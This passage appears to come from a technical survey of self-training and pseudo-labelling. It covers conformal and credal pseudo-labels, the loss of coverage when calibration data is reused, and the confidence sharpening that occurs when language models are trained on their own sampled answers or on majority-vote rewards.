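Here a_soft is p minus the average p among people with the same values of the control variables, such as age, and a_hard is the same difference for the 0-or-1 label. A researcher can compute κ without knowing G or Y.

Without control variables, the formula becomes

κ = (average p above the cut-off) − (average p at or below it).

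The regression compares the average outcomes of the people labelled 1 and the people labelled 0. Because p is calibrated, its average in each group equals the share of true members. If p is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the difference in average outcomes is τ times the difference between the two shares.

Suppose p is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, each for a quarter of the people, and the true difference τ is 10.

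| Treatment of p | κ | Estimate of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 6 |
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Keep only people with p = 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 8 |
| Regress Y on p itself | – | 10 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the accuracy of label 1 from 80% to 90%, but it makes the estimate worse because people with p = 0.7 now get label 0. Keeping only the confident cases reduces the bias but discards half of the data.

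In simulations with 3,000 people and control variables, κ was 0.25 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.95, and the estimates agreed with the formula within sampling error. They agreed much less closely when Kurbucz kept only confident cases. At a cut-off of 0.95, the formula implies a squared bias of 0.09 for a true effect of 1, but the simulated value was 7.0. Only 57 people on average remained at that cut-off, though the results already departed from the formula at 0.65, where more than 1,600 remained.

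The bias was small in census data on income and education, where the classifier was more informative. With 2,000 labelled people, hard labels recovered about 92% of the true coefficient. A regression on the labelled people alone was still more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.02 compared with 0.05 for hard labels.

Kurbucz considers only one round of pseudo-labelling and assumes that p is calibrated. Repeated self-training can make κ misleading. If further training moves the four probabilities in the example to 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the labels at a cut-off of 0.5 and the estimate of 6 stay the same. But the computed κ rises from 0.6 to 0.98, which makes it look as if there is almost no bias.

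### When training corrects early errors

Despite these problems, self-training often improves accuracy considerably. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the full method of Arazo and colleagues reduced test error from 43.6% with supervised training to 8.8%.

Calibration can improve during self-training. *CATCHFed* (2025) applies self-training to a model that many devices train together without sharing their data. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell over the training rounds to 5.9 percentage points, compared with 27.1 and 15.5 for two earlier methods.

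Loh and colleagues improved both accuracy and calibration by changing the last layer of the network. Their method draws several sets of weights for this layer, averages the resulting predictions, and accepts a pseudo-label only if those predictions vary little. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, adding this to UDA raised accuracy from 44.0% to 59.7% and lowered ECE from 49.1 to 31.0 percentage points. If both models were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence fell only from about 93% to 91%, and most of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

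The new layer may not account for all of the improvement, because this version also sharpened its pseudo-labels much less. For the fox picture, the original setting would raise the target for "dog" from 0.70 to 0.95, while the new setting would raise it only to 0.73. Adding the same kind of layer to FixMatch, which kept its hard labels, raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

Early errors can disappear if similar images have mostly correct pseudo-labels. Suppose the network cannot yet tell ten pictures of foxes apart, and the pseudo-labels are "fox" for eight of them and "dog" for two. The network minimizes its average loss on these pictures by predicting 0.8 for "fox" and 0.2 for "dog" on every one. If it learns this prediction and then relabels the pictures, all ten become "fox". If six of the ten pseudo-labels were "dog", all ten would become "dog".

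This correction works only if the network relabels the pictures before it memorises each one's label. Once it has memorised them, it will reproduce the two errors. Mixup and dropout make memorisation harder, which may be why they helped in the experiments on CIFAR-10.

Pseudo-labels can also correct errors when they come from a more reliable prediction than the one they train. In FixMatch, the label comes from a slightly altered version of an image, which is usually easier to recognise than the distorted version, so it can correct a wrong prediction on the distorted one. But Mishra and colleagues found that after some training, the model already gave both versions the same top label for more than 80% of the accepted images. On those images, the pseudo-label only makes the model more confident in its existing answer.

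The method does not penalise large logit gaps on images whose two versions disagree, to avoid interfering with this correction. Extending the penalty to those images worsened accuracy and ECE for FlexMatch and FreeMatch, but lowered ECE for FixMatch.

Relabelling an image or using a second view of it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake on nearly all images of one kind. For example, if it labels most images of white foxes as dogs, whether or not the images are distorted, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones and reinforce one another. Correcting them then requires true labels for white foxes that outweigh the pseudo-labels in training.

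## Prediction sets as training labels

A hard pseudo-label pushes the model towards one answer even when the model gives another answer almost the same probability. Training on a set of possible answers, with a known error rate, would be more cautious. *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposed replacing hard pseudo-labels with conformal prediction sets, because networks' output probabilities are poorly calibrated. Other methods train on ranges of probabilities. In each case the conformal guarantee applies to the first round of pseudo-labels, and further training undermines its assumptions.

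### From p-values to a set of distributions

In *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier (2022) train on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions over the labels. They hold back L labelled images for calibration and treat each unlabelled image as follows.

1. Score every calibration image with its true label. One of their two nonconformity scores is the largest probability of any other label minus the probability of the label itself.
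2. Compute the same score for each candidate label of the unlabelled image.
3. Give each candidate a p-value, which is 1 plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as its own, divided by L + 1.
4. Divide the p-values by the largest one, so that the top label gets 1. Call the result π(y).
5. Form the credal set from all distributions in which the total probability of any group of labels is at most the largest π(y) in that group.
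6. Set the loss to zero if the model's prediction lies in the credal set. Otherwise, use the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between a member of the set and the prediction.

As in FixMatch, the set comes from a slightly altered version of the image, and the loss applies to a heavily distorted one.

The earlier picture of a fox has probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "cat", so the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If 9, 3 and 1 of 19 calibration scores are at least as large as these, the p-values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and π is 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The credal set contains every distribution that gives "cat" at most 0.2 and "fox" and "cat" together at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.6 for "dog".

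If the model gives the distorted version probabilities of 0.4 for "dog", 0.5 for "fox" and 0.1 for "cat", the nearest distribution in the set has 0.60 for "dog", 0.33 for "fox" and 0.07 for "cat". The gradient on the logit for "dog" is −0.2, compared with −0.6 for a hard pseudo-label, and it becomes zero once the prediction enters the set.

For a model that has not yet trained on the calibration or pool images, the true label's p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ, for every δ. Dividing by the largest p-value can only raise the others, so π has the same property. Like marginal coverage, this guarantee holds only on average over images. In the example, "fox" has a p-value of 0.2, so this is not an error at δ = 0.05, but training still pushes "dog" towards 0.6. If 2% of the pool are white foxes that the model confidently mistakes for dogs, "fox" can have a tiny p-value on all of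 them without violating the guarantee. In 2023 slides, Lienen and colleagues list validity for individual inputs as an open question.

### Accuracy and coverage in the experiments

Lienen and colleagues compared their method with FixMatch, three related methods and an earlier version that builds credal sets from the model's confidence. The conformal versions took their calibration images from the labelled data, so they had fewer labels to train on. The table gives test accuracy for six of the ten settings, averaged over three runs. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

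| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | Credal sets from confidence | Conformal, difference score | Conformal, ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 87.1% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 47.7% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 66.8% | 67.8% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, 250 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 85.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

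One of the two conformal versions had the highest accuracy in five of the ten settings, but several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. If a team has only 40 labelled examples and reserves 4 for calibration, no p-value can be below 1/5, so the method can never firmly rule out a label.

The clearest gain came on a dataset of handwritten characters with 62 classes of very unequal size. With 250 labels, accuracy was 59% with conformal credal sets, compared with 50% with confidence-based ones. The model remained overconfident in the harder settings. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, both conformal versions had an ECE of about 35 percentage points, compared with 42 for FixMatch.

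Lienen and colleagues also checked how often the true label of an unlabelled training image had a π of at most δ. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the rates for the ratio score were 2.2%, 3.1% and 4.3% at δ = 5%, 10% and 25%. These rates are within the guarantee but are weak evidence for it, because the top label always has a π of 1. An error is possible only where the top label is wrong, and the trained network was wrong on about 6% of test images. The confidence-based sets, which have no guarantee, passed the same check. Lienen and colleagues call the error rates optimistic, because the network had already trained on these images and the calibration sets were small.

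In their experiments on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, the conformal method's advantage over ordinary pseudo-labels depended on having extra facts for calibration. When both methods trained on 40% of the facts and the conformal method had another 40% for calibration, it did better on 14 of 18 measures. When each method had 50% of the facts in total and the conformal method had to reserve part of its share for calibration, ordinary pseudo-labels did better on all 18.

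### Venn-Abers intervals

In *Self Learning using Venn-Abers predictors*, Rodriguez, Bordini and colleagues (2023) point out that a credal set built from p-values always contains a distribution that gives one label a probability of 1. Training on such a set therefore never lowers the model's confidence in the top label. In the fox example, a prediction of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.005 for each of the other labels lies inside the set and has zero loss.

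Their own method, for problems with two labels, can lower confidence. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the model's score rises. For each unlabelled input, the method adds the input to the calibration set with label 0, fits the function and takes the function's value for that input, p₀. It repeats this with label 1 to get p₁. If the input and the calibration points are exchangeable, the value obtained with the true label is a calibrated probability. Since the true label is unknown, the method keeps the interval from p₀ to p₁.

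Suppose six calibration points have scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. A new input scores 0.70. If we label it 0, the labels at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 are 1, 0 and 0. These are out of order, so the function averages them and p₀ is 1/3. If we label it 1, only the labels at 0.60 and 0.65 are out of order, so p₁ is 1. The interval from 1/3 to 1 is wide because there are few calibration points. With many points near the new score, p₀ and p₁ are nearly equal.

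The loss is zero when the prediction is inside the interval and otherwise grows with the prediction's distance from the nearer end. If the model predicts 0.95 and the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.78, training lowers the prediction towards 0.78. The calibration labels can therefore counteract overconfidence.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets with 80 labelled training points and at least 20 calibration points. They compared the intervals with hard pseudo-labels, added in small batches in order of confidence, and with soft pseudo-labels for the whole pool. After 30 rounds of self-training, the intervals gave the highest accuracy on four datasets, usually by less than one percentage point.

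The exception was Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person has a high income. Accuracy was 74.5% with intervals, 71.3% with soft labels and 57.8% with hard labels, where it started to fall after the fifth round. The intervals prevented a collapse, but about three quarters of the people in Adult have the lower income, so always predicting "lower" would do about as well. The experiments measured accuracy but not whether the intervals stayed calibrated from round to round.

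### Later methods

Some later methods keep the set-valued labels but not the calibration data. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) takes the probability that annotators or another model give to the best-supported label, uses it as a lower bound, and lets the remaining probability go to any label. For the fox picture, it would accept any distribution that gives "dog" at least 0.7. It does not check this bound against true labels.

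*Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (2025) uses conformal sets to remove some of the candidate labels from training inputs that have several. It calibrates on the classifier's own labels and claims validity for the true label. Such a claim needs an assumption that limits the classifier's errors, as the earlier bounds for pseudo-labelled calibration show.

Language models usually get less protection. According to *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025), several methods fine-tune a model on outputs chosen by its own confidence. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a calibration step for reward models, which predict which of two answers a user will prefer. It labels new comparisons in rounds and, after every epoch, refits its calibrators using only comparisons with true labels. However, the same comparisons appear to train the reward model, so its scores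 may be more accurate on them than on new comparisons. *PerSPL* restarts the reward model from random weights in each round, which removes what the old weights memorised, but the old pseudo-labels still influence training.

### Errors among the selected labels

A simple way to use prediction sets is to train only on inputs whose set contains a single label. Coverage over the whole pool does not guarantee the same coverage on these inputs. With α = 0.05, up to 5% of all sets may miss the true label. If 60% of the sets contain a single label and all the misses are among them, 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%, of the single labels are wrong. If only 10% of the sets contain a single label, half of those labels could be wrong.

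With two labels, the worst case is normal, because a set that contains both labels always includes the true one. In the example of a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidence, α was 0.1 and 63% of inputs received a single label. All the misses were among these inputs, so 16% of the single labels were wrong. Training on credal sets selects more mildly, since wide sets often have zero loss and narrow ones provide most of the training signal.

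Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, restore a guarantee by making α smaller when fewer inputs are selected. For single labels and a pool of m inputs, their procedure amounts to this:

1. Select every input whose prediction set at level α has at most one label.
2. If this leaves S inputs, recompute their sets at the stricter level αS/m.
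3. Drop the inputs whose sets now have more than one label, and repeat from step 2 until none drop out.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 inputs have single labels at α = 0.05. The level falls to 0.03 (60% of 0.05), where perhaps 5,000 inputs still qualify, then to 0.025, where 4,800 do, and settles at 0.024. At that level, on average at most 240 of the 10,000 sets miss the true label, which is 5% of the 4,800 selected inputs. This arithmetic is not a proof, because the same calibration scores determine both the selection and the sets, but Gazin, Heller and colleagues prove that the expected share of misses among the selected inputs is at most α. A p-value cannot be below 1/(n + 1), so a level of 0.024 requires at least 41 calibration labels.

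For numerical predictions, *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines Venn-Abers calibration with intervals whose coverage holds conditional on the model's prediction. The intervals keep their coverage under any fixed selection rule that depends only on that prediction.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to labels produced by AI models. Its method limits the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts. That share stayed below the target for image labels, answers to questions and open-ended text from language models.

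*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) instead combines AI labels with expert ones and bounds the error of the whole dataset with high probability. If AI labels make up 60% of the dataset and the experts are always right, a 5% bound allows an error rate of up to 8.3% among the AI labels. Both methods work with a fixed collection or with test data from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) allows the data to shift and has experts check random cases, which controls the long-run error rate among the unchecked cases too.

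### One calibration set over several rounds

In the first round, the calibration labels determine the p-values or the threshold, which affect the pseudo-labels. The second model trains on those pseudo-labels, and the team then scores it on the same calibration points. Swapping a calibration point with a new test point before the first round could therefore change the second model. This violates the symmetry condition, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

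The pool causes a separate problem even if the calibration set is new, because by the second round the model has trained on the pool inputs but not on the calibration inputs.

The published guarantees do not cover these later rounds. Lienen and colleagues recompute their p-values for every batch, over about 262,000 training steps, with the same calibration set. The validity result they rely on assumes that the calibration set is separate from the training data, and their own theorem is about how to compute the loss. Rodriguez and colleagues also keep one calibration set, and suggest redrawing it from the labelled data as future work. Redrawn points would not be fresh if an earlier model had trained on them. *Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (2026) also refreshes its conformal predictor in every iteration, using one calibration split. Gazin,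 Heller and colleagues assume that the scores come from independent training data or depend symmetrically on the calibration and test points.

The loss of coverage on new inputs may be small if little information passes from the calibration set to the model. Suppose the n calibration points are independent draws and the team rounds each threshold to one of M values. After T rounds, at most Mᵀ different models could have resulted, if everything else about training is fixed. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

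coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((T ln M + ln(1/η)) / 2n).

For n = 1,000, M = 100 and η = 0.05, the last term is 3.9 percentage points without reuse, 6.2 after one earlier round and 15.7 after ten. These are worst-case values. Credal methods pass on a whole list of calibration scores at every step, so the bound is useless for them, though the actual loss may still be small.

A team can avoid reusing calibration points by taking new ones in each round or by keeping some for the end. The table compares these options for a team with 1,000 calibration labels, four rounds of pseudo-labelling and a 90% coverage target.

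| Use of the 1,000 labels | Guarantee for the pseudo-labels | Guarantee for the final sets on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All of them in every round and at the end | First round only | None |
| 200 new ones in each round and 200 at the end | Every round, if the pool is treated symmetrically | Yes, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points |
| 500 reused in all rounds and 500 kept for the end | First round only | Yes, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points |

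In the second option, the team treats the pool symmetrically by adding the unlabelled inputs of all future calibration groups at the start. The team uses each group's labels only in that group's round.

Collecting new labels in every round is worthwhile if the team needs to limit errors in the pseudo-labels themselves, for example because it will publish the labelled dataset. If the team only needs reliable final predictions, keeping one larger labelled set for the end is better.

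## Language models trained repeatedly on their own answers

A hard pseudo-label treats the model's top answer as certain, so training on it makes the model more confident. Language models usually sample each word from their own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, and training on these samples should leave confidence unchanged on average. If confidence rises anyway, the cause lies in the sampling method, the number of times the model trains on each answer, or the way answers are rewarded.

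### Why exact samples have no average effect

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. Training on y moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y). If the model itself draws y, the average gradient over all possible answers is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y) divided by p(y), and the rest follows because probabilities always add up to 1.

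Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%. A training step on "Canberra" widens the gap between the two logits by an amount proportional to 0.3, and a step on "Sydney" narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The model draws "Canberra" 70% of the time, so the average change in the gap is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

This result holds only on average, and only for the first step. That step moves the model towards the answer, so if the team trains on the same answer again, it is no longer a fresh sample from the model's current probabilities.

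The entropy of the two probabilities starts at 0.611, using natural logarithms. If each step changes the logit gap by exactly the amounts above, the entropy after one step on a sampled answer averages 0.594 over the two possible draws. After a second step on the same answer, it averages 0.552, so the second step removes more than twice as much entropy as the first. Both steps raise the probability of whichever answer the model drew. With small steps, a single pass removes a negligible amount of entropy.

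### Five rounds with a small model

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested what happens to the confidence of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, by repeating the following round five times.

1. The model answers the same 3,000 factual questions, with one sampled answer of at most 32 tokens (word pieces) for each.
2. The model trains on these answers for two epochs. The training uses LoRA, which fits a small set of added weights and then merges them into the model.
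3. The updated model starts the next round.

They tested every version of the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option letter, after correcting for its general preference for some letters.

At the start, the model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Its confidence could hardly rise further, and any change that lowered it would have looked like an improvement in calibration. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model first, fitting a temperature of about 10.5 on half of the questions. They kept that temperature for all later rounds and compared confidence with accuracy on the other half.

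Over five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but mean confidence ended 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. Without the temperature correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 1.5 points, which shows why the calibrated start was needed.

The model also became slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within sampling noise. The decline was clearer in the fifth of questions where the model was most confident. Accuracy there fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 16 errors in 120 answers to about 24.

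Eight extra errors could be due to chance. Average precision, which uses all the questions but gives more weight to confident answers, provides stronger evidence. It fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically significant drop in each of the three runs.

### Repeated answers and truncated sampling

The standard loop departs from exact sampling by training on each answer twice and by drawing the answers with top-p sampling. At each step, top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.95, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

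If the model gives one token a probability of 0.96, top-p sampling always picks that token. Training then raises its probability towards 1, because the other tokens are never sampled to offset the increase. The share of steps whose top token had a probability of at least 0.95 rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds. As the model sharpens, truncation therefore removes more of its variety, and training on the truncated samples sharpens it further.

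Sumit and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's answers. It fell by 60% over four rounds of the standard loop, from 0.293 to 0.117 per token. The table gives the average share of entropy that remained after each round, where 1 means no sharpening.

| Training on each answer | Top-p sampling | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.795 | 0.856 |
| Once | 0.944 | 1.003 |

Training once on exact samples kept the entropy flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last measured round. This agrees with the zero-gradient argument, but this result and the other figure for exact sampling each come from a single run.

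Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation, but some of the apparent effect of repetition comes from the amount of training. In a control, the model trained twice on half of the answers, which takes as many steps as training once on all of them. It kept 0.881 of its entropy per round, which is more than halfway through the improvement from 0.795 to 0.944.

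Stable entropy on the training questions also did not keep the model calibrated elsewhere. In the run with flat entropy, mean confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 7.3 points below accuracy. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently makes its predictions more confident, and that putting more weight on tokens it is unsure of has the opposite effect. This explanation fits all their runs, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

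### What the remedies changed

Researchers have proposed several remedies for overconfidence and for model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data narrows what a model produces. Sumit and colleagues applied the following remedies to the same loop and ran each three times.

- Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities.
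- The focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.49 at p = 0.3.
- Training on two exact samples per question exposes the model to some of its own disagreement.
- Mixing in reference data replaces half of the model's answers with the datasets' own.

The table shows the results after five rounds. One ECE column uses the original temperature, and the other uses a temperature that the team updates without labels, using a method explained below.

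| Training | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE, original temperature | ECE, updated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +4.9 points | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Each answer once | 0.727 | −1.7 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −1.9 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −13.2 | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| Two exact samples | 0.742 | −6.9 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
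| Half reference data | 0.720 | −19.0 | 19.2 | 7.4 |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% throughout. The entropy bonus, truncated cross-entropy and a single pass kept confidence close to accuracy, but none of them clearly improved AUROC. The focal loss and the second sample improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Reference data made the model the most underconfident, although it would have looked like the best remedy judging by uncorrected ECE, which fell by 7.2 points.

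Selecting answers by confidence had the opposite effect. Training only on the more confident half of its answers left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half left it underconfident by 0.3 points. This was one run with one selection rule, but the direction is plausible because the most confident answers contain the least disagreement.

The ranking results are somewhat tentative. The focal loss did not differ reliably from the random-half control, so its advantage may come partly from training less. The comparisons rest on three runs each, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. All the remedies were tested on one model and one set of multiple-choice questions, and confidence in open-ended answers may behave differently.

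### Recalibration by matching entropy

If self-training mainly changes a model's temperature, adjusting a single number each round should correct most of the damage. Sumit and colleagues chose that number without new labels.

1. At the start, fit a temperature on labelled questions and record the average entropy of the calibrated predictions on the evaluation inputs.
2. After each round, run the new model on the same inputs.
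3. Choose the temperature that brings the average entropy back to its starting value.

For all but one training method, matching entropy gave an expected calibration error (ECE) within one percentage point of that from refitting the temperature on labels. The exception was label smoothing, which trains on softened targets. Its ECE was 10.2 points after matching entropy and 8.1 after refitting on labels. In one run with Qwen3-8B, training on reference data alone raised ECE to 24.7 points under the old temperature. Matching entropy reduced it to 5.7, and refitting on labels reduced it to 5.9.

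These results provide little evidence about repairing overconfidence. In the standard loop, ECE was 9.0 points before and after matching, and a temperature fitted on labels reduced it only to 8.9. With 300 test questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 6 points by chance, so a small correction would be hard to detect. All the large shifts that the method repaired in the 1.7B model were towards underconfidence.

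Matching entropy also assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. Suppose self-training raised accuracy from 57% to 70%. Restoring the old entropy would hold mean confidence near 57% and leave the model underconfident by about 13 points. If accuracy fell to 45%, the same correction would leave it overconfident. Accuracy barely changed in these experiments, so this weakness could not show up in the results.

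The method is most useful after training with a loss that improves ranking. With the focal loss, matching entropy reduced ECE from 14.7 to 9.4 points, and AUROC after the correction was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop.

### Self-improvement through prompting

A model can also reuse its own answers without being trained on them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked two language models to answer multiple-choice questions, comment on their answers and revise them, over several rounds. The models were Llama-2-7B and a version of Llama trained to reason at length.

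Huang and colleagues report that ECE tended to rise over the rounds and that answers with high confidence became less accurate. In most of these experiments the weights never changed, so the zero-gradient argument and the effects of repeated training don't apply. Instead, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer, and they suggest that the model favours what it has already written. Lower accuracy may also explain part of the rise in ECE, since Llama's accuracy declined over the rounds of plain prompting.

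The study's fine-tuned models were trained on data from an earlier project on self-correction, not on labels the models had repeatedly produced, so the study does not directly measure self-training over rounds. Compared with plain prompting, fine-tuning reduced ECE for the standard Llama and increased it for the reasoning model.

Huang and colleagues also compared calibrating before the first revision, after every revision, and once at the end. They recommend calibrating after every revision in their abstract, but their results and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end. For the standard Llama, the other two schedules gave a higher ECE than no calibration. The results are the better guide, and they fit the expectation that later revisions can undo an early correction.

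### A threshold fixed at round 0

A conformal threshold also becomes outdated when the model changes. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the less likely one is correct. Its nonconformity score, one minus its probability, is 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 includes it in the prediction set. If training doubles the logits, the odds against the correct answer rise from 4:1 to 16:1. Its probability falls to 0.06 and its score rises to 0.94, so the same threshold now excludes it.

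The top answer is unchanged, so accuracy would not reveal the problem. As in the earlier temperature example, recalibrating would move the threshold to about 0.97 and put the correct answer back in the set.

The effect on coverage depends on how many true labels lie near the threshold. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated two-label classifier with evenly spread confidence, a threshold of about 0.68 gave 90% coverage. Doubling the logits while keeping the same threshold reduces coverage to about 84%, while accuracy stays at 75%. Sumit and colleagues measured overconfidence of 4.9 points but did not measure conformal coverage. Multiplying this classifier's logits by 1.4 produces the same overconfidence and reduces coverage to about 87%. If training instead makes the model less confident, coverage under the old threshold rises and the prediction sets become larger.

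In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five language models on sequences of tasks. After each task, they measured coverage on all the earlier tasks using thresholds set before the update. The models were trained on true labels, so this is not self-training, but it shows how far coverage can move when a model changes.

Across seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy fell by three points. Shihab and colleagues conclude that coverage can collapse before accuracy does.

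The paper's most detailed example is weaker than it looks. After Pythia-1.4B trained on a sentiment task, its coverage on MNLI fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. MNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing among the three labels would give about 33% accuracy. The model started at 30%, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen much further. On the sentiment task itself, where the model started with 80% accuracy, coverage stayed near 90% after most of the updates.

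The average losses at the end of a sequence also cannot show which loss came first. Sumit and colleagues had planned to test whether calibration worsens in an earlier round than accuracy. One of their three runs supported this and the other two were inconclusive.

Coverage at a threshold q is the share of true-label scores at or below q. When the model changes, coverage at q can therefore change by at most the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of these scores. In the Pythia experiment, this gap explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes, while accuracy changes explained 18%. The 89% partly follows from the definitions, because coverage is a point on the same distributions.

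The table compares ways to recalibrate Llama-3 8B after a mixed sequence of tasks.

| Calibration after the updates | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 points |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all the tasks together | 5.6 |
| New threshold for each task, from 200 labelled points | 1.8 |

A temperature fitted with labels still left a loss of 11.4 points. Matching entropy without labels can at best approximate such a temperature, so it is not a reliable way to get conformal coverage.

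Recomputing the threshold after each update restores the conformal guarantee, and the team can reuse the same 200 data points each time because those points never influence training. Ten standard methods for preserving accuracy were not enough to preserve coverage. The most accurate of them, which replayed 5% of the earlier training data, reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 percentage points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 percentage points.

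### Rewards from a majority vote

Training on sampled answers treats them all alike, whereas reinforcement learning gives each answer a reward and makes the rewarded answers more likely. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model this way on the test questions without using their true answers.

1. The model draws many answers to each question.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
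3. Every sampled answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward.

If the majority answer has probability p, the expected reward is p. With two possible answers, the gradient of p with respect to the gap between their logits is p(1 − p). The gradient is positive whether or not the majority is right, so training makes the model more confident in the majority answer even with exact sampling.

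The table compares how strongly, on average, each reward pushes the model towards the more likely answer, assuming there are enough samples for the vote to select that answer. The last row is for a reward for low entropy, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025).

| Training signal | Average push | At p = 0.55 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top answer as a hard label | 1 − p | 0.45 | 0.30 |
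| Reward for matching the majority | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reward for low entropy | p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Sharpening was a side effect in the experiments of Sumit and colleagues, but some training methods directly reward it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show theoretically that rewards computed from a model's own outputs sharpen its initial distribution. This helps if the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly if it does not. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell for every such method, and when it collapsed depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

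*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a majority vote can be wrong either because the model's most likely answer is wrong or because a small sample fails to find the most likely answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.55 and a single wrong answer has 0.45. A vote among five samples picks the wrong answer 41% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 16%. If the probabilities are reversed, a larger sample makes the wrong pseudo-label more likely.

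*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward as reliable only while the correct answer wins the majority vote. Once it loses, every sample with that answer gets a reward of zero, and training makes the answer even rarer.

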